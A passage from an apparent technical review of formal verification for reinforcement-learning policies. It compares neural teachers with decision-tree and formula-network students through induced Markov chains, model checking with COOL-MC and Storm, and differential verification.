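Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behavior changes more sharply with the task than behavior that ignores safety. A teacher that ignores the cubes can fly to two neighbouring targets in almost the same way, while a safe one may have to pass a cube on a different side for each. For a class of linear systems, they prove a lower bound on how much more sharply the best controller changes with the task when it must also withstand the worst disturbance. The bound can be arbitrarily high, but for some systems it is too low to guarantee any difference.

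The experiment does not show that the students of safe teachers were less safe, because the researchers measured how far the students' commands differed from their teachers', not how often the drones entered a cube or lost control in a gust. A 12% error may be harmless in open space, while a much smaller one may cause a crash beside a cube. Slutzky and colleagues also tested only neural network students, not trees. Trees may have the same difficulty, since a tree needs more leaves to follow a policy that changes sharply.

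## How teacher and student are formally compared

When researchers claim that a tree is safer or less safe than its network, they are usually comparing a proof about the tree with an estimate for the network. They verify the tree but only run the network in simulation, as Farooq and Iqbal did with their drones. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues could say that the network didn't lose the game the tree lost, but they couldn't say whether it lost others.

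Under the strict property, a single failed run in simulation proves that the network is unsafe. If a checker proves the student safe in the same model, the property is reversed, as it was for the eight networks that failed in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Clean runs cannot prove the network safe, because it may still fail from a start state that nobody has tried. If the student fails its check and the network has completed a million clean runs, copying may have lost the property, or the network may never have had it. Simulation alone therefore cannot show that a student has lost or inherited a strict property. A probabilistic limit is easier to test, because enough runs give an interval for the network's failure probability, and the whole interval may lie on one side of the limit.

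### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison checks both policies for the same property, using the same environment model, start states and time horizon. For example, the mountain-car proofs that cover 15–30% of the start positions can't be used to compare a tree with a network tested from all of them. If the network chooses its actions at random in operation, the comparison has to include that randomness.

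Checking teacher and student on the same model does not always make the results equally reliable. The Turtlebot model used by Jain and colleagues can produce false alarms, so their proofs for the tree ensembles are more reliable than their finding that the network hits a wall from several steps away. Showing that a student is safer than its teacher requires a counterexample for the teacher that the real system can reproduce.

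The comparison also needs several teachers and several students copied from each. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights may differ in safety, and so may two trees copied from the same network. With only one teacher and one student, researchers cannot separate the effect of copying from this variation. If they train twelve students and report the safest, they should also say how many of the other eleven passed.

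### Building the induced Markov chain

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks networks and trees in the same way. It connects trained policies to Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM. The tool uses only the action a policy takes in a given state, not its internal structure, so the size and type of the network don't matter.

The tool needs a complete model with finitely many states and all transition probabilities. It then works as follows.

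1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give this state to the policy and record the action it chooses.
3. Look up in the model which states can follow that action, and with what probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for every new state, but don't go beyond states where the property is already decided, such as a crash.
5. When no new states turn up, pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the event.

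The result is the induced Markov chain, in which no choice of action remains, so all the remaining randomness comes from the environment. Storm computes the failure probability by solving one equation per state, which sets the probability of failing from that state equal to the average of its successors' failure probabilities. The answer is exact for the model, apart from a very small numerical error.

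A policy that acts at random needs only a small change. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes an extension that follows every action the policy might take. With π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over all a.

The chain is often much smaller than the full model, because a policy visits only some of the states. The table gives results for networks that Gross and colleagues checked in 2022 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

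| System | States in the full model | States in the chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | Negligible |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 seconds | Negligible |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Failed |

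On the 10 × 10 grid, the policy reached almost every state, but fixing its actions cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could handle the resulting chain. Building this chain took most of the time. Querying a tree would probably be faster than querying a network, but the tree's chain could be just as large.

More recent case studies use the method on models of modest size, such as those in Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, which have between 17 and 16,496 states. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the tool computes the probability that a patient survives when a network chooses the treatment. Repeating the check without one of the network's inputs measures how much survival depends on that input.

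Many of the systems in distillation studies don't fit these limits. Cart-pole has continuous positions and speeds, so an engineer would have to round them to a grid, and the result would hold only for the rounded system. The policy must also be memoryless, which rules out networks with memory, like those of Farooq and Iqbal's drones, unless the state includes the memory's contents. Even without memory, five drones on 400 cells have about ten trillion joint positions, far too many to list.

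No published study seems to have built the chains for both a network and a tree distilled from it, although the method would allow it.

### A worked example at an edge

Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery edge. It crosses quickly when the network controls it, but moves more cautiously and often makes no progress when the tree does.

| Result of one attempt | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 95% | 50% |
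| Stays at the edge | 0% | 48% |
| Falls | 5% | 2% |

The network's failure probability is 5%. The tree's is higher than 2%, because a tree that is still at the edge takes the same action again and can fall on any later attempt. Let x be the probability that it ever falls. Either it falls at once, with probability 0.02, or it stays, with probability 0.48, and is back where it started. So

x = 0.02 + 0.48x, which gives x = 0.02 / 0.52 ≈ 3.8%.

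At a limit of 4%, the tree satisfies the property but the network violates it. This is a reversal, even though the two policies disagree every time they reach the edge.

The exact formula for the difference in safety gives the same result. If the tree makes one attempt and the network then takes over, the failure probability is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 4.4%, which is 0.6 points below the network's 5%. The tree makes 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.92 attempts on average, so the total difference is 1.92 × 0.6 ≈ 1.15 points, which matches the gap between 5% and 3.85%.

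The tree's failure rate depends on the horizon. It fails in only 2% of runs over one step and just under 3% over two, so comparing the tree over one step with the network over a full run would overstate the tree's advantage. The tree also needs almost twice as many attempts, which could count against it if the property included a deadline.

Because 3.85% is so close to 4%, simulation would need about 60,000 runs to give a 95% confidence interval narrow enough to confirm that the tree meets the limit. The chain's failure probability comes from a single equation, but it is only as accurate as the 2% in the model. If the tree really falls in 2.1% of attempts and still stays in 48%, its failure probability is 4.04% and it violates the property.

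### Studies that verified both policies

The most direct evidence comes from *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), which ran a formal checker on 26 networks and on students trained to imitate them. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and driving a truck along a road with icy patches. Most of the tasks have at least 100 million states, and some have more than 10⁴⁴, too many to build an induced chain. The study used predicate abstraction, which groups states, and allowed each check up to 24 hours.

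The students are formula networks rather than trees. Their hidden units compute logical formulas about the state, such as "the truck is at location 3 and carries a package". For each action, a final layer adds up the weights of the formulas that are true, and the student chooses the action with the highest total. Like a tree, a formula network uses yes-or-no tests that people can read, but many formulas can influence one decision.

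Putrich and colleagues trained some students to predict the action the teacher chose and others to predict the teacher's estimated value for every action. The table shows the results for formulas built from conditions in the task description. The goal and failure rates are averages over simulated runs.

| | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No result in 24 hours | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
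| Neural teachers | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
| Students trained on the chosen action | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Students trained on action values | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

For one of the package-delivery tasks, the checker proved the teacher unsafe but a student trained on its action values safe. It proved a student safe in only four tasks, including this one, so at most three of the four safe teachers had a student it could prove safe. For at least one safe teacher, the students were either unsafe or their safety remains undecided.

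Most of the other comparisons are less interesting because the teachers were unsafe too. The checker proved one of the 26 teachers unsafe and reached no result on 21. Of those 21, 18 failed in simulation, which shows that they violated the strict property, so at least 19 teachers violated it. The other seven never failed in simulation. The checker proved four of them safe and reached no result on the other three.

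Putrich and colleagues compared two groups of students that learned from the same teachers, one trained on the chosen action and the other on action values. For each task, they picked the student with the highest goal rate and compared its failure rate with the teacher's. Students trained on the chosen action failed less often than their teachers on seven tasks and more often on two. Those trained on action values failed less often on one task and more often on eleven, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The training method may therefore matter more for safety than the simple form of the student.

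But training on action values also produced more proofs of safety. Putrich and colleagues suggest that the student learns which actions to avoid from the teacher's negative estimates for unsafe ones, although formula networks often cannot reproduce the estimates accurately enough to reach the goal. A policy that circles forever without reaching the goal also counts as safe, so a proof may be little evidence that the policy is useful.

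The comparison gives the students one advantage, because the researchers tried twelve combinations of settings for each kind of student and counted the best verification result, while each task had a single teacher. The property is also strict, since one unlucky sequence of events is enough to violate it. The unsafe package-delivery teacher failed in less than 1% of simulated runs, so students might well inherit a property that allowed failures in up to 1% of runs. Vinzent and colleagues' probabilistic form of predicate abstraction could in principle check such a limit for both teacher and student.

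Jain and colleagues' tree ensembles are closer to ordinary decision trees, and their results are now almost complete. Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), checked 30 of these ensembles with a different method, which stores whole sets of states as compact diagrams of yes-or-no tests. In each round, it finds which newly reached states lead the ensemble to each action and computes all their successors together. For one ensemble that stacks six blocks, this took 12 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for predicate abstraction.

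Of the 30 ensembles, 28 are known to be safe and one unsafe. The remaining one is unresolved, but it has no unsafe run of up to 28 steps. Many of the neural teachers have no result yet, so it is not known how many of the 28 safe ensembles inherited their safety from them.

The unsafe ensemble can be compared with a safe one that learned the same package-delivery task from the same network. The unsafe ensemble has 10 shallow gradient-boosted trees, while the safe one is a random forest of 20 deeper trees. Jain and colleagues report unsafe runs for neural policies on this task, so the network is probably unsafe like the boosted trees, and only the forest differs from it in safety. The boosted trees had completed 10,000 simulated runs without a failure, but Schubert and Höller's search found an unsafe state one step from a start state.

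### Checking that two policies behave identically

An engineer deciding whether a tree can replace a network may not need to know the failure probability of either. If both policies induce the same chain, every event in the model has the same probability under both.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used COOL-MC to make this comparison. They wanted to find policies that show the Rashomon effect, in which several models make the same predictions but rely on different inputs. For each policy, they built the induced chain for the same property, then compared the chains' states and transition probabilities.

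The teacher was an optimal policy, computed by Storm, for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The policy succeeds with probability 1. One hundred neural networks learned to imitate it, starting from different random weights but using the same data, which contained the teacher's action in every state of the model. The networks fell into ten groups, and those within a group had identical chains. The largest group, of 82 networks, completed all five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 networks had a lower probability of doing so, and some never completed five jobs.

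This amounts to a formal comparison of one teacher with 100 students, except that here the students are the neural networks. The property carried over to 82 of them. Gaps in the training data cannot explain the 18 failures, so some of the networks must have fitted the data imperfectly in states that mattered for the property.

Networks that behave identically on one task may behave differently on another. Gross and colleagues tested five networks from the largest group by giving the taxi more jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing them all.

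| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The networks had agreed only in the states of the five-job chain, and the longer tasks lead to states outside it. A check for identical behaviour therefore has to be repeated whenever the task or the range of start states changes.

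For a network and its tree, the check could be simpler. A program can compare the two policies' actions in every state that the tree reaches. If the actions always match, the network reaches the same states with the same probabilities, and any result for the tree holds for the network too. If they differ in a few states, the program could allow both actions there. Gross and colleagues use such permissive policies, and Storm can compute the best and worst cases over all ways of choosing among the allowed actions. If the worst case meets the limit, so do the network, the tree and any system that switches between them. At the slippery edge, the worst case would be 5% and the best 3.8%.

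An agreement rate just below 100% cannot replace this test. In Gross's 2026 experiments, a large language model wrote the weights of small networks directly, and a model checker then computed how well each network met its requirement. One requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. After the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0.

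Gross measured this share over all undecided states in the model, including those the taxi never reaches. The edited network was wrong in at most about 110 of the model's 6,880 states, but every run must have passed through at least one where the mistake was fatal. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network and the probability returned to 1. The teacher here was a list of optimal actions and the student was a network, but a tree with the same few mistakes would fail in the same way.

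### Bounding the difference between two networks

When no model is available, or the model has too many states to list, researchers can still compare two networks directly. Differential verification computes how much their outputs can differ over a whole region of inputs. NeuroDiff, a tool from 2020, does this for two networks with the same layers and slightly different weights, such as a network and a copy compressed by rounding its weights.

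Analysing the two networks separately gives loose bounds on how much their outputs differ. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 10, and a unit computes 1.00x in one network and 1.01x in the other. The units' separate ranges, 0 to 10 and 0 to 10.1, allow a difference of up to 10.1. But both networks receive the same x, so the real difference is 0.01x, at most 0.1. Differential verification tracks this difference from layer to layer. A ReLU unit cannot increase it, and each layer adds the effect of its own changed weights. If the final bound is too loose, the tool can divide the input region and analyse the parts separately.

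Even when two policies' outputs differ very little, one may be safe and the other unsafe, because a small change in scores can change which action scores highest and is therefore chosen. If "left" scores 5.00 and "right" scores 4.99, lowering the score for "left" by 0.02 switches the choice to "right". If every score is within δ of its counterpart in the other network, the two networks are certain to choose the same action only where the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 2δ. Some later tools therefore check whether two networks always choose the same action.

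With continuous actions, such as the force on a cart, small differences can build up. Suppose the difference between the actions moves the system by at most δ per step, and the dynamics multiply any existing gap between the two runs by at most L. After t steps the gap is at most

δ · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

If L is 0.9, gaps from earlier steps shrink and the total stays below 10δ. If L is 1.05, the bound after 200 steps is about 346,000δ, so even δ = 0.001 allows a gap of 346 units. If a network provably stays a certain distance from all bad states, a near-copy is also safe as long as that distance is larger than the bound on the gap. In an unstable system, the bound soon exceeds that distance and the guarantee no longer holds.

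NeuroDiff's method does not apply directly to a tree, because a tree has no layers to match with those of a network. But a tree takes one fixed action in each leaf, so an engineer can use an ordinary network verifier to check whether the network takes the same action throughout the box of inputs that reach that leaf. Each check concerns a single decision, and Marzari and colleagues describe checks of this kind as within reach of mature tools in their 2026 survey.

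The verifier's answers could be combined with a proof about the tree. When a checker computes the tree's reachable boxes, it also finds which leaves, or parts of leaves, the tree uses. If the verifier proves that the network chooses the same action as the tree in all of them, the two policies make identical runs and the tree's proof also covers the network, even if the policies disagree elsewhere. One of the drones' trees has about 1,800 leaves, so it would need at most about 1,800 checks if the verifier could handle its network. But if the two policies disagree in even one state inside the reachable boxes, the argument fails, and the engineer would have to split the box, correct the tree or show that the disagreement is harmless.
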